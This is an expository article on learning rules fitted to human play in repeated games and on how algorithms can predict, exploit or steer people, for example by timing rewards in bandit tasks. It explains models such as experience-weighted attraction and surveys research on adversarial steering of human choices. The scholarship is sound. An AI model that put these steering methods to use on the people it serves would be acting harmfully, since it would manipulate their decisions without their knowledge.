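# Humans as predictable learners that algorithms can steer

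## Repeated games, learners and steering

When people make the same kind of choice many times, their earlier choices and the results affect what they choose next. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have found simple rules that predict part of this adjustment. An algorithm can use such a rule to win a competitive game, to push someone toward an option by timing their rewards, or to help a group cooperate. Researchers disagree about how well any of this works with real people, and much of their evidence comes from short games with small stakes.

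The vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which one person's result depends on what others do.

### Games and mixed equilibria

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as consisting of two or more players, a set of strategies for each player and a payoff function for each. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. In experiments it usually stands for points or cash, which may not match what the player values. Nachbar (2023) points out in the lecture notes *Game Theory Basics I* that an experimenter controls the prizes but cannot observe what they are worth to the players, who may also be altruistic or spiteful. In a repeated game, the same players play the same game round after round, and each can take earlier rounds into account when choosing. A learner is a player, human or machine, whose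 next choice follows some rule based on past choices and payoffs.

In matching pennies, about the simplest competitive game, two players choose heads or tails at the same moment. One player, the matcher, wins 1 from the other if the choices agree and loses 1 if they differ. Rock-paper-scissors has three moves, each of which beats one of the others and loses to the third. A win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores 0. Both games are zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss.

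In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who expects a particular move can beat it, but random play avoids this problem. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each move, and in a mixed equilibrium neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In equilibrium, players choose each side of the coin with probability one half in matching pennies, and each move with probability one third in rock-paper-scissors. If the matcher's opponent in matching pennies tosses a fair coin, she wins and loses equally often whether she plays heads or tails. Her average payoff is 0 either way, so she has no reason to prefer one over the other. The same reasoning applies to her opponent.

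This protection also keeps a player from exploiting a weak opponent. If she tosses a coin, she averages 0 against both a brilliant opponent and someone who plays heads every time. To earn more, she must stop tossing the coin and act on a guess about what the other player will do, and a good opponent can then take advantage of her. Nachbar advises players in repeated games to avoid any pattern that the other side could easily detect and exploit. He mentions a report that a captain of the submarine USS Lapon used dice to make his hard turns unpredictable, since such turns reveal a trailing submarine.

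### What a prediction is worth

Suppose a learner in matching pennies plays heads with probability 0.7, and the matcher knows this and always plays heads. The matcher wins one point in 70 per cent of rounds and loses one point in the other 30 per cent, so she earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points a round on average.

The same sum works for any method of prediction. If a player predicts the opponent's move correctly with probability *p* and acts on the prediction, her average payoff is

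*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1.

At *p* = 0.5 she earns nothing on average, so nobody can expect to beat a fair coin. At *p* = 0.55 she earns an average of 0.1 a round, and at *p* = 1 she wins every round. Small edges are hard to detect. A player with 55 per cent accuracy expects to be 10 units ahead after 100 rounds, but luck typically moves a 100-round total by about 10 units in either direction.

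A learner can be predictable without favoring either move. If she strictly alternates between heads and tails, her move counts match the mixed equilibrium, but anyone who spots the pattern can predict her with accuracy *p* = 1. A study of how predictable people are therefore has to look at the order of their moves as well as the totals.

In rock-paper-scissors a wrong prediction can lead to a tie or a loss, so a player's average payoff depends on how often each happens. If a player predicts correctly with probability *p* and the mistakes split evenly between ties and losses, the average payoff is *p* − (1 − *p*)/2, which is 0 at *p* = 1/3 and 0.25 at *p* = 1/2. Nachbar gives the example of an opponent who plays rock one time in six, paper one time in three and scissors half the time. Playing rock to beat scissors earns only 1/6 on average, because the opponent plays paper twice as often as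 rock.

### The two-option reward task

Some experiments have no opponent in the ordinary sense. In a two-option reward task, often called a bandit task after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", a person repeatedly chooses between two options and learns after each choice whether it paid. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) describes a version with 100 trials. A reward schedule determines whether one option, both or neither has a reward on each trial. The person collects a reward only if she picks an option that has one on that trial, and she never finds out what the other option would have paid.

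Dan and Loewenstein used the task to launch a competition to design the schedule that most strongly pushes people toward one option, which the designers choose beforehand. They measured success by the bias, the percentage of trials on which the person picks the favoured option, so 50 means no effect. They required every schedule to place exactly 25 rewards on each option, so designers could favour one only through the timing of rewards. Without this rule, a designer could reward the favoured option every time and the other one never. About 6 × 10⁴⁶ schedules satisfy the rule.

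Timing can matter because the person never sees a reward behind the option she ignores, yet that reward still counts toward the option's 25. A designer who can guess her next choice can use up the unwanted option's rewards on turns when she won't see them and be tempted.

### Predicting, exploiting and steering

Predicting a person means stating her next choice, or its probability, before she makes it. Prediction alone does not make her worse off. In *Models that learn how humans learn*, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory of earlier inputs, to predict each participant's next choice in a bandit task. The participants were 34 people with unipolar depression, 33 with bipolar depression and 34 healthy controls. The researchers wanted to better describe how these people learned and decided, not to win anything from them or to change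 their choices.

Exploitation means earning more than the equilibrium payoff by predicting a player's next move. It need not change the player's behaviour. The learner who plays heads 70 per cent of the time may keep doing so throughout the game. Steering means choosing one's own actions, or a person's rewards, to move that person's later choices toward a chosen goal.

The same model of a person can be used to exploit her or to steer her, and these goals can conflict. A person playing matching pennies against an algorithm might follow a strict rule, repeating her move after a win and switching after a loss. She wins when the coins differ, and the algorithm wins when they match. To make money, the algorithm predicts her next move from the rule and matches it, so she loses and switches every round while it earns 1 each time. To keep her on heads, it has to let her win whenever she plays heads,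 so it plays tails and pays her 1 every round. Real people don't follow rules this strictly, so a model of them can only give probabilities for their next move.

### Playing a game and setting the rewards

An algorithm can steer a learner just by playing a game with her when her best move depends on what it does. Suppose both want to coordinate on option A or option B. If both choose B, the algorithm gets 10 and the learner gets 8. If both choose A, these payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, both get 0. The learner would prefer that both play A, but if the algorithm plays B in every round, she gets 8 from B and 0 from A, so she learns to play B.

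In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) studied this kind of steering mathematically. Their learner is a "no-regret" learner, whose average payoff over a long game falls short of the best single fixed choice by a margin that shrinks to zero. Earlier work had shown that an opponent who knows such a learner's payoffs can, under mild conditions, steer it and earn almost as much as the best fixed strategy could ever earn. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar proved that this is not always possible when the opponent doesn't know the learner's payoffs. They constructed two games that differ only in those payoffs and showed that, for every method the opponent might use, some no-regret learner makes it fall short of that level by a constant amount per round in one of the games. Steering becomes possible again if the opponent can estimate the learner's payoffs early enough, for instance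 because it knows the rule by which the learner updates.

In some games, an algorithm can't steer a person this way, however much information it has. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. Each player can cooperate or defect, and a person playing against an algorithm earns the following payoffs, taken from Nachbar's notes:

| The person's choice | If the algorithm cooperates | If the algorithm defects |
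|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 0 |
| Defect | 6 | 1 |
| Cooperate, with a payment of 3 for doing so | 7 | 3 |

Without the payment, defecting earns the person 2 more than cooperating if the algorithm cooperates and 1 more if it defects. She therefore earns at least 1 less in every round in which she cooperates than she would by defecting. If she is a no-regret learner, those rounds must become a negligible share of a long game, whatever the algorithm plays. If the algorithm can pay her 3 whenever she cooperates, cooperating earns her 1 more than defecting when the algorithm cooperates and 2 more when it defects, so the same learner shifts to cooperating.

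The example depends on the kind of learner. A person may cooperate without any payment if they expect defecting today to bring retaliation tomorrow, or if they repeat whatever has worked well without considering what the other choice would have brought. An algorithm's moves have some influence on such people even in this game.

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) analyses a mediator who watches no-regret learners play and may pay them. The mediator can bring about any outcome with unlimited money, but steering fails in a long enough game if the total budget is fixed. If the budget can grow with the length of the game and the target is an equilibrium in which each player sticks to one move, the average payment per round can fall toward zero.

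A stag hunt shows how a mediator can steer learners to cooperate without having to keep paying them. Two hunters get 2 each if both hunt the stag, a hunter who goes after a hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and a lone stag hunter gets 0. The mediator promises to pay a lone stag hunter slightly more than 1. Hunting the stag is now the better choice whatever the partner does, so both learn to do it, and the mediator then almost never has to pay. In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator would have to keep paying to sustain mutual cooperation, because it is not an equilibrium.

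These theorems concern idealised learners, and whether people resemble them is an empirical matter, but the difference in power does appear in the design of experiments with people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, gave an algorithm control of the rewards in a bandit task with Dan and Loewenstein's limit of 25 rewards per option. On each trial it could place a reward behind the left option, the right option, both or neither. In another of their experiments the algorithm could act only as a player in a ten-round trust game. In each round a human investor received 20 units and sent any portion to the algorithm. The experimenters tripled that portion, and the algorithm returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of it. If the investor sent nothing, the algorithm had nothing to return, so it could not reward or disappoint her in that round.

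### Three views and five questions

Researchers have drawn three different lessons from work on people as learners.

An algorithm that models how a person learns can steer her toward choices that someone else has picked, even under tight limits on the rewards. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained algorithms against a neural network that imitates human choices, and report that volunteers then moved toward the algorithms' targets in all three of their tasks.

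Other researchers apply similar methods to goals that participants share, such as cooperation or a fair division. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, trained a social planner, an algorithm that sets the rules of a group game for the group's benefit. Most players preferred the rule it found for dividing the proceeds of a joint investment.

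On the third view, people learn and react, but they also anticipate how others will adjust, accept lower payoffs now to teach them, and punish partners who treat them badly. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2000), in *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, found that their learning rule, experience-weighted attraction (EWA), describes and predicts behaviour better when it allows for this teaching.

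The views part on five questions.

1. How predictable are people's moves in rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies? The accuracy *p* sets a ceiling on what anyone can win from them.
2. Do people notice when an algorithm exploits them, and can they escape? In matching pennies a player who notices can always fall back on a coin, which holds any opponent to an average of 0.
3. Does steering need an accurate model of the person? A rule of thumb, such as placing the favoured option's rewards early, might do nearly as well.
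4. Does steering grow with data and modelling power? More of either helps only as long as human behaviour contains regularities that current models miss.
5. Do the laboratory results carry over to the AI systems people deal with? George, Iyer and colleagues, in *Attractor Inversion*, write that billions of people interact every day with systems that control the delivery of rewards. The volunteers in the bandit task of Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan played 100 trials for 40 cents, plus one cent for each choice that paid.

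## The learning rules fitted to human play

To predict or steer a person, an algorithm needs a model of how the person's next choice depends on earlier ones. Two older models are reinforcement learning, in which people repeat choices that have brought high rewards, and fictitious play, in which they guess the opponent's next move from past moves and choose the best reply. A third, experience-weighted attraction (EWA), dates from the late 1990s and includes the other two as special cases. Under all three rules, a player keeps a score for each option, updates the scores after every round, and tends to pick options with higher scores.

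### Reinforcement learning

Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, built a family of models on regularities that psychologists had noted in learning. In the basic model, each option *j* has a propensity *q*ⱼ, which is a positive number. After round *t*,

*q*ⱼ(*t* + 1) = *q*ⱼ(*t*) + payoff, if the player chose *j*

*q*ⱼ(*t* + 1) = *q*ⱼ(*t*), if she did not

and she then chooses option *j* with probability *q*ⱼ divided by the sum of all the propensities.

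Suppose two options start with propensities of 5 each. The player picks the first and earns 2, so the propensities become 7 and 5, and she picks the first again with probability 7/12, or 58.3 per cent. Much later, with propensities of 70 and 50, a reward of 2 from the first option raises that probability only to 59.0 per cent. Learning slows with practice, as it does in many psychological experiments. Two common refinements are forgetting and experimentation. Forgetting shrinks every propensity by a fixed fraction each round, so recent payoffs count for more. Experimentation adds a small part of each payoff to the options the player did not choose, so no option disappears for good.

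Roth and Erev compared the models with experiments on three games in which players move in turn. The games have similar equilibria in theory, but players approached the equilibrium in only two of them. The exception was the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer almost nothing, yet proposers keep offering much more than that. Reinforcement learning can explain why. A proposer earns nothing when his greedy offers are rejected, so he quickly learns to offer more. A responder who rejects a tiny offer loses very little, so she learns to accept such offers only slowly, and by then proposers have already learned to offer more.

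Erev and Roth (1998) applied the approach to games whose only equilibrium is mixed, and found that even a model with one free parameter predicted play better than the equilibrium did. Mookherjee and Sopher (1997), in *Learning and Decision Costs in Experimental Constant Sum Games*, had people play constant-sum games with four or six moves per player, where the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total. Play departed substantially from equilibrium. In the model that best explained how it changed, players weight each move according to its average payoff so far.

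To use the rule, a player needs to know only what she chose and what she received. That makes it a natural model for the two-option reward task, where she sees nothing else. Others include CATIE, which combines several simple tendencies, such as inertia and following trends.

### Weighted fictitious play

In fictitious play a player keeps count of the opponent's moves. Each move *k* has a weight *n*ₖ, which changes after every round:

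*n*ₖ(*t*) = φ *n*ₖ(*t* − 1) + 1, if the opponent played *k*

*n*ₖ(*t*) = φ *n*ₖ(*t* − 1), if not

The probability the player assigns to her opponent playing *k* next is the weight *n*ₖ divided by the sum of the weights. She uses these beliefs to calculate the expected payoff of each of her options. In the strict version she picks the option with the highest expected payoff, and in the versions researchers fit to data she is more likely to pick options with higher expected payoffs.

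The number φ (phi), between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the player discounts old moves. Suppose the opponent has played heads three times and then tails. With φ = 1, every move counts equally, and the player expects heads with probability 3/4. With φ = 0.5, the weight on heads is 0.125 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.875 and the weight on tails is 1, so she expects heads with probability 0.47. With φ = 0, she expects the opponent to repeat the last move.

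Belief learning, unlike reinforcement learning, assumes that people act on beliefs about what their opponent will do, so researchers can test it by asking people for those beliefs. *Comparing Learning Models With Ideal Micro Experimental Data Sets* had people play a constant-sum game with two moves each for 60 rounds, against either one fixed opponent or a new one drawn at random each round. Each round they also stated what they expected the opponent to do, and were paid in a way that rewarded honest answers. For most of the 28 people whose choices the study analysed, a model that used these stated beliefs fitted better than reinforcement learning or EWA. That suggests people do act on beliefs, but form them in some way that a decaying count of past moves doesn't capture. An algorithm that sees only a person's choices can't use this model directly, because it doesn't have their stated beliefs.

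### Experience-weighted attraction

Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience‐weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, combined the two rules. A player has an attraction *A*ⱼ for each option *j*, and an experience weight *N*, which measures how much past experience stands behind the attractions. After each round both change:

*N*(*t*) = ρ *N*(*t* − 1) + 1

*A*ⱼ(*t*) = [φ *N*(*t* − 1) *A*ⱼ(*t* − 1) + *w*ⱼ(*t*) πⱼ(*t*)] / *N*(*t*)

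Here πⱼ(*t*) is the payoff that option *j* earned, or would have earned, against the move the opponent actually made. The weight *w*ⱼ(*t*) is 1 if the player chose *j* and δ if she did not. The attractions then determine the probability of each choice through the logit rule:

*P*ⱼ(*t* + 1) = exp(λ *A*ⱼ(*t*)) / Σₖ exp(λ *A*ₖ(*t*))

The four parameters have separate jobs.

- δ (delta) is the weight on forgone payoffs, meaning what the other options would have paid. At 0 the player learns only from what she received. At 1 a missed payoff counts as much as a real one.
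- φ is the decay rate of past attractions. A low value can mean that she forgets, or that she deliberately discards old information because she thinks the situation is changing.
- ρ (rho) is the decay rate of the experience weight. It decides whether attractions are averages or running totals.
- λ (lambda) is the choice sensitivity. At 0 she chooses at random, and as it rises she picks the option with the highest attraction more and more reliably.

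The parameter ρ controls whether attractions behave more like averages or sums. Suppose one option always pays 1, the other always pays 0, past attractions don't fade (φ = 1), and λ = 1. If ρ = φ, the attractions are averages, so the gap between the options settles at 1 and the player picks the better one about 73 per cent of the time, however long she plays. If ρ = 0, the attractions add up, so after five rounds the gap is 5 and she picks the better option more than 99 per cent of the time. Some people settle on one option like this, and others keep trying both.

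The older rules appear at particular settings:

| Setting | Resulting rule |
|---|---|
| δ = 0, ρ = 0 | Reinforcement learning on accumulated payoffs |
| δ = 0, ρ = φ | Reinforcement learning on average payoffs |
| δ = 1, ρ = φ | Weighted fictitious play |
| δ = 1, ρ = φ = 1 | Standard fictitious play |
| δ = 1, ρ = φ = 0 | Best reply to the opponent's last move |

Fictitious play is on this list, although the EWA formulas contain no beliefs, because EWA attractions equal the expected payoffs of weighted fictitious play when δ = 1, ρ = φ, and the starting attractions match some starting belief. The product of *N*(*t*) and *A*ⱼ(*t*) is a running total of payoffs. With δ = 1, that total is φ times the previous total plus what option *j* would have earned against the opponent's latest move. With ρ = φ, the experience weight *N*(*t*) is φ times its previous value plus 1. Dividing the total by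 the weight gives the average payoff of *j* against all the opponent's past moves, with older moves discounted by φ. This average is also the expected payoff of *j* under the beliefs of weighted fictitious play. Under these conditions, a player who scores every option by what it would have earned behaves exactly as if she were forming beliefs.

The original Roth and Erev model also differs from EWA's version of reinforcement learning in that it sets each action's probability to its share of the total score, instead of using the logit rule. In *Experience-Weighted Attraction Learning in Coordination Games*, Camerer and Ho (1998) compared the logit rule with a power rule, of which taking shares is the simplest case, and found that the logit rule generally fitted better.

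### Two rounds by hand

The rules can make different predictions after very few rounds. Suppose that in a game of matching pennies, the player wins if the coins match and the opponent wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. The player starts with *N* = 1 and an attraction of 0.5 for each side, and all three rules use φ = 0.8 and λ = 2.

In the first round both players choose heads. She earns 1, and tails would have earned her 0. Her running total becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.4 for heads and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 for tails. These totals are the same under every rule because the forgone payoff was 0. The rules differ only in the experience weight, which is 1 for reinforcement learning, 1.8 for fictitious play and 1.4 for EWA.

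In the second round she chooses heads again and the opponent chooses tails. She earns 0, and tails would have earned her 1. Her total for heads falls to 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12 under every rule. Her total for tails is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 plus δ times the forgone 1, which is 0.32 for reinforcement learning, 1.32 for fictitious play and 0.82 for EWA. The new experience weights are 1, 2.44 and 1.56, respectively.

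| | Reinforcement learning | Weighted fictitious play | EWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | δ = 0, ρ = 0 | δ = 1, ρ = 0.8 | δ = 0.5, ρ = 0.4 |
| Attractions of heads and tails after round 1 | 1.40 and 0.40 | 0.78 and 0.22 | 1.00 and 0.29 |
| Probability of heads in round 2 | 88% | 75% | 81% |
| Attractions of heads and tails after round 2 | 1.12 and 0.32 | 0.46 and 0.54 | 0.72 and 0.53 |
| Probability of heads in round 3 | 83% | 46% | 59% |

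After one round the rules differ only in degree, but after two they predict that the player will lean toward opposite choices, so an opponent who wants to exploit the player has to know which rule the player follows. He should play tails against the reinforcement learner and heads against the fictitious-play learner, though heads would give him only a small edge. If he mistakes a fictitious-play learner for a reinforcement learner and plays tails, he wins 46 per cent of the time, less than the 50 per cent he would win by tossing a coin.

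### What the tests found

Camerer and Ho tested EWA on three data sets, from constant-sum games with mixed equilibria, a coordination game and the beauty contest. In the coordination game, each player's payoff depends on the median choice of her group. In the beauty contest, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to some fraction, such as 70 per cent, of the average. They estimated the parameters on part of each data set and used them to predict the rest. This matters because EWA, with five free parameters, is more flexible than its rivals, and a flexible model can fit the data it has seen even if it predicts new data poorly.

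The estimates of δ were mostly around 0.5, so a payoff that a player missed affected her about half as much as one she received. φ was between 0.8 and 1, and ρ ranged from 0 to φ. The tests generally rejected both special cases in favour of EWA, but belief models did better in some of the constant-sum games. In the 1997 version of the paper, reinforcement models often beat belief models on the data used for fitting but lost to them on the data held back.

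Camerer, Ho and Chong write in the chapter *Behavioural Game Theory* that they and others had by then fitted EWA to about 40 data sets. It often predicted better than its special cases, but reinforcement learning did equally well in games with mixed equilibria. In their plot of the estimates from 20 data sets, the points are scattered, whereas they would cluster at one simple rule's settings if people everywhere used that rule. Many of the points for games with mixed equilibria do fall near reinforcement learning on average payoffs.

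Neither simple rule is enough to explain play in some games. In the beauty contest only the winner is paid, so a pure reinforcement learner who loses learns nothing. But real players all moved toward zero, the equilibrium, and by the fifth period half of them chose numbers from 1 to 10. They must have been learning from payoffs they missed.

Fictitious play has trouble explaining how people play the traveller's dilemma. Two players each name a price from 80 to 200. Both receive the lower price, and the player who named it gets a bonus while the other pays a penalty of the same size. Suppose the bonus is 50, one player names 80 and the other names 100. The first earns 130, but 99 would have earned her 149, so fictitious play moves her toward 99. *Behavioural Game Theory* gives a weight of 0.63 on forgone payoffs for this game, which reduces the missed 149 to 94. That is less than the 130 she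 received, so she stays at 80. In the experiments, prices converged sharply on 80 in the late rounds, and belief learning predicted too few choices of exactly that price.

### Self-tuning EWA

If EWA's parameters differ from game to game, nobody can know in advance what they will be in a new game. Critics also objected that EWA had too many parameters. In *Self-tuning experience weighted attraction learning in games*, Ho, Camerer and Chong addressed both objections by replacing most of the parameters with functions of what the player has seen, leaving only λ to estimate.

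The most important function, a change detector, sets φ by comparing the opponent's latest move with the whole record of past moves. For each possible move, it takes the share of rounds in which the opponent has played it, subtracts 1 if it was the latest move, and squares the result. These squares add up to a surprise index *S* between 0 and 2, and φ = 1 − *S*/2. If an opponent plays the same move nine times and then a new one, *S* = 0.9² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 and φ = 0.19, so the player discards most of what she had learned. If the opponent never changes, *S* = 0 and φ = 1, so she keeps everything. In games with a mixed equilibrium some variation is normal, so the index compares the record with a window of recent rounds instead of the latest move alone.

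The forgone weight δ is φ divided by the number of moves that players use in equilibrium, so it can never exceed 1/2 in matching pennies or 1/3 in rock-paper-scissors. A third function determines whether attractions add up or average out, based on how concentrated the player's own choices have been.

Camerer, Ho and Chong estimated the models on 70 per cent of the participants in each of seven games, then used them to predict every choice made by the remaining 30 per cent. The table shows the percentage of choices in which the player took the option the model gave the highest probability. The last column is for quantal response equilibrium, a model in which players make mistakes but do not learn.

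| Game | Random guess | Self-tuning EWA | EWA | Weighted fictitious play | Reinforcement learning | Noisy equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental divide (coordination) | 7 | 47 | 47 | 25 | 45 | 5 |
| Median action (coordination) | 14 | 74 | 79 | 82 | 74 | 49 |
| Beauty contest | 1 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Traveller's dilemma (pricing) | 0.8 | 46 | 43 | 36 | 41 | 27 |
| Constant-sum games, mixed equilibrium | 21 | 36 | 36 | 34 | 33 | 35 |
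| Patent race | 18 | 65 | 65 | 53 | 65 | 40 |
| Market entry | 50 | 70 | 70 | 66 | 70 | 51 |
| All games, one set of parameters | | 51 | 49 | 40 | 46 | 36 |

Self-tuning EWA has its clearest advantage in the last row, where each model has to use the same parameters in every game, except for choice sensitivity. An algorithm playing against people in a game for which it has no data is in the same position. For someone who wants to beat people at matching pennies, the constant-sum row matters more. In those games, the models guess people's choices correctly about 15 percentage points more often than chance, and their hit rates are almost the same.

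Some readers suspected that the designers had adjusted their functions to fit these seven games. In response, the designers offered at conferences in 2001 to analyse any data that people sent them by the end of the year, and they received three data sets. *Behavioural Game Theory* reports on the first, another beauty contest, in which self-tuning EWA did well but not as well as belief learning. Camerer, Ho and Chong's *Functional EWA* covers ten games and an earlier version of the model. In those games, either that version or the full EWA generally predicted best.

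### The economic value of a model

A model's hit rate is a poor measure of how much money its forecasts could earn, because a correct forecast may be worth a lot in one round and nothing in another. Ho, Camerer and Chong, in *The Economics of Learning Models*, therefore measured how much more participants would have earned if they had followed a model's advice. In each round, the model forecasts the other players' moves from what has happened so far and recommends the best reply. The model's economic value is the gain over what the participant actually earned.

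If everyone is in equilibrium, the value is zero or negative, because players already predict each other perfectly. A positive value means that the people in the experiment could have earned more by using the model, so the value measures the potential for exploitation.

*Behavioural Game Theory* gives values for the seven games, with the parameters for each game estimated from the other six. Following self-tuning EWA would have raised players' earnings by 49.9 per cent in the beauty contest, 10.3 per cent in the traveller's dilemma and 1.5 per cent in the median-action game, but lowered them by 2.7 per cent in the market-entry games. In the constant-sum games, it would have raised earnings by 7.5 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for reinforcement learning, 3.0 per cent for EWA and 1.1 per cent for fictitious play, while following the noisy equilibrium would have lowered them by 1.8 per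 cent. Models with nearly identical hit rates in those games can therefore have quite different effects on earnings.

These calculations use recorded games, and nobody played against the model. A real opponent who starts losing may change how she plays. *Behavioural Game Theory* leaves out this "boomerang effect" and calls it small in most games. *The Economics of Learning Models* corrects for the effect of one round's advice on future earnings and still finds that most models have value, with self-tuning EWA adding the most. Neither covers an opponent who realises that someone is predicting her.

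### Telling the rules apart

Different rules can produce the same behaviour, which makes it hard to tell which one people use. Ordinary matching pennies, with payoffs of 1 and −1, is an extreme case. If a player chooses heads and wins, heads gains 1 and tails, which would have lost, gains −δ, so heads gains 1 + δ relative to tails. If she loses, heads loses 1 + δ relative to tails. The forgone weight δ therefore only scales the gap between the options, as λ does. If two players share φ and ρ and begin with no preference, one with δ = 0 and λ = 2 will choose heads with the same probability in every round as one with δ = 1 and λ = 1, so no amount of data from this game can distinguish them.

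The worked example avoided the problem only because a lost round paid 0. With that payoff, a win moves the gap by 1 and a loss moves it by δ, so a researcher can estimate δ by comparing the two reactions. If the same two rounds had paid 1 and −1, all three learners would have ended up leaning slightly toward tails. Whether the comparison works depends on how the player feels about a loss, which, as Nachbar noted, an experimenter cannot observe.

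Salmon (2001) studied the wider problem by simulating players who followed known rules, and found that the standard statistical methods often had trouble recovering those rules. Camerer, Ho and Chong are more optimistic. Citing Salmon along with Cabrales and Garcia-Fontes (2000), they write that if a simpler rule had generated the data, EWA estimates would generally reveal it, for many games and reasonable sample sizes. Both can be right, since the answer depends on the game. Ichimura and Bracht (2001) concentrated on a game with a single mixed equilibrium, where the problem is worst, and proposed a different way of writing the general model so that its parameters could be estimated. If two rules always predict the same move, an algorithm can use either. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the algorithm relies on the rule in a new game, or uses it to work out how a person would react to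 something she has never experienced.

### Players who differ

Most of these estimates describe an average player, which can mislead if people differ. In a group where some people simply like heads, others simply like tails, and nobody learns, anyone who has chosen heads often will probably choose it again. Fitting one model to the whole group, as if it were one person, will tend to make these fixed preferences look like reinforcement. *Behavioural Game Theory* cites Wilcox (2003), who found that differences between players lower the estimate of δ in games with mixed equilibria, which may explain why low values fit so well there. Some of the support for reinforcement learning in competitive games could come from this error.

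Camerer and Ho's 1998 study of coordination games allowed for two groups of players with different parameters and found that people differed. Ho, Wang and Camerer later estimated the parameters separately for each player, in games where players knew only the range of payoffs they might have missed. The players fell into two clusters, and neither matched reinforcement learning or belief learning. Self-tuning EWA captures some of these differences, since players with different histories will have different values of φ and δ, but it can't account for players who react differently to the same history.

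None of the rules, in their usual form, can represent a pattern such as strict alternation between heads and tails. They score single moves, so a player who alternates looks almost random under them. Camerer and Ho, who designed EWA, acknowledge that real strategies may depend on history. Because they score single moves, the rules also do badly when people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperate to keep the other side cooperating. A later version, sophisticated EWA, adds players who know that others are learning.

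### Equilibrium with noise

Quantal response equilibrium offers a check on whether learning is needed at all, because its predictions stay the same from round to round. It assumes that players choose better options more often than worse ones, following the logit rule, and have correct expectations about one another's mistakes. Across all seven games this model did worst, with a pooled hit rate of 36 per cent against 51 for self-tuning EWA. That is unsurprising in games where behaviour changes a lot, such as the beauty contest.

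In constant-sum games with mixed equilibria, the noisy equilibrium predicts almost as well as self-tuning EWA. Over the 960 held-back choices in that row of the table, self-tuning EWA assigned a (geometric) average probability of 23.7 per cent to the move a player actually made, and the noisy equilibrium assigned 23.3 per cent, which is a finer comparison than hit rates give. Behaviour in these games is so close to stationary that a model of learning has little to explain.

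*Learning in experimental 2 × 2 games* (Chmura, Goerg and Selten, 2012) tested how well learning rules reproduce the overall frequency of each move and how well they predict an individual's next move. It applied self-tuning EWA, reinforcement learning and two new rules to 12 games with two moves per player. In impulse-matching learning, players respond to the payoffs they missed, with extra weight on losses. In action-sampling learning, they recall a few of the opponent's past moves and reply to that sample. The two new rules reproduced the overall frequencies well, but self-tuning EWA was best at predicting what individuals did from one round to the next. Only self-tuning EWA and impulse matching predicted individual moves better than a forecast made from the overall frequencies. Since an algorithm has to predict one person's next move to steer them, reinforcement learning's failure on this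 test counts against using it for that purpose.

Researchers can also choose games that suit a theory. *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations* avoids this by drawing two-move constant-sum games at random. It treats every model as an approximation and measures how large its prediction errors are on average.

### Rules found by a search

Theorists devised all the rules so far. In *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans*, LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues (2025) instead searched for a rule with SINDy, an algorithm from physics and engineering that starts with a list of possible terms and finds a short equation that fits the data.

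Participants inspected phones from a factory, one at a time, for 100 trials. After each phone they reported the probability that the next one would work, an expectation that researchers in this field normally have to infer from choices. They earned a bonus of three cents whenever their answer was within five per cent of the truth. The true probability drifted from trial to trial, slowly for the 455 people in the first study and faster for the 177 in the second.

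The standard rule for this kind of learning is the Rescorla–Wagner model, which is linear. If *Q* is the current expectation and *r* is 1 for a working phone and 0 for a defective one, the change in *Q* is α(*r* − *Q*), where α is a learning rate. The search could have returned this rule, but in both studies it found a different one:

change in *Q* = *a r* − *b Q*²

with *a* = 0.11 and *b* = 0.24 in the first study, and 0.10 and 0.17 in the second.

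Under the linear rule, expectations settle around the true probability. Under the quadratic rule, they settle near √(*ap*/*b*), where *p* is the true probability. With the numbers from the first study, a person facing a true probability of 0.2 ends up expecting about 0.30, and one facing 0.8 ends up expecting about 0.61. Even if every phone worked, her expectation would stop rising at √(*a*/*b*), about 0.68. Above that point, the quadratic rule predicts that a success should lower her estimate, which the linear rule never allows. When people above the stable point saw a working phone, their estimates did fall, by an average of 0.167 in the first study and 0.085 in the second.

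The quadratic rule explained only about 20 per cent of the variation in the first study, compared with 14 per cent for the linear rule. In the second study, the figures were 19.6 and 17.4 per cent. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance and call it exploratory. Some of the drop after a success may also be unrelated to learning, since a person who happens to give a very high answer on one trial will tend to give a lower one on the next.

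The second part of the work is better evidence. LaFollette and colleagues put the quadratic rule inside existing models of more complicated decisions, including two-armed bandits, and tested it on nine published data sets. It predicted better than the original models in eight. If the result holds, a person who already expects a reward would gain little from another one and would react strongly when it fails to arrive, so someone who designed a reward schedule assuming linear learning would place some rewards badly.

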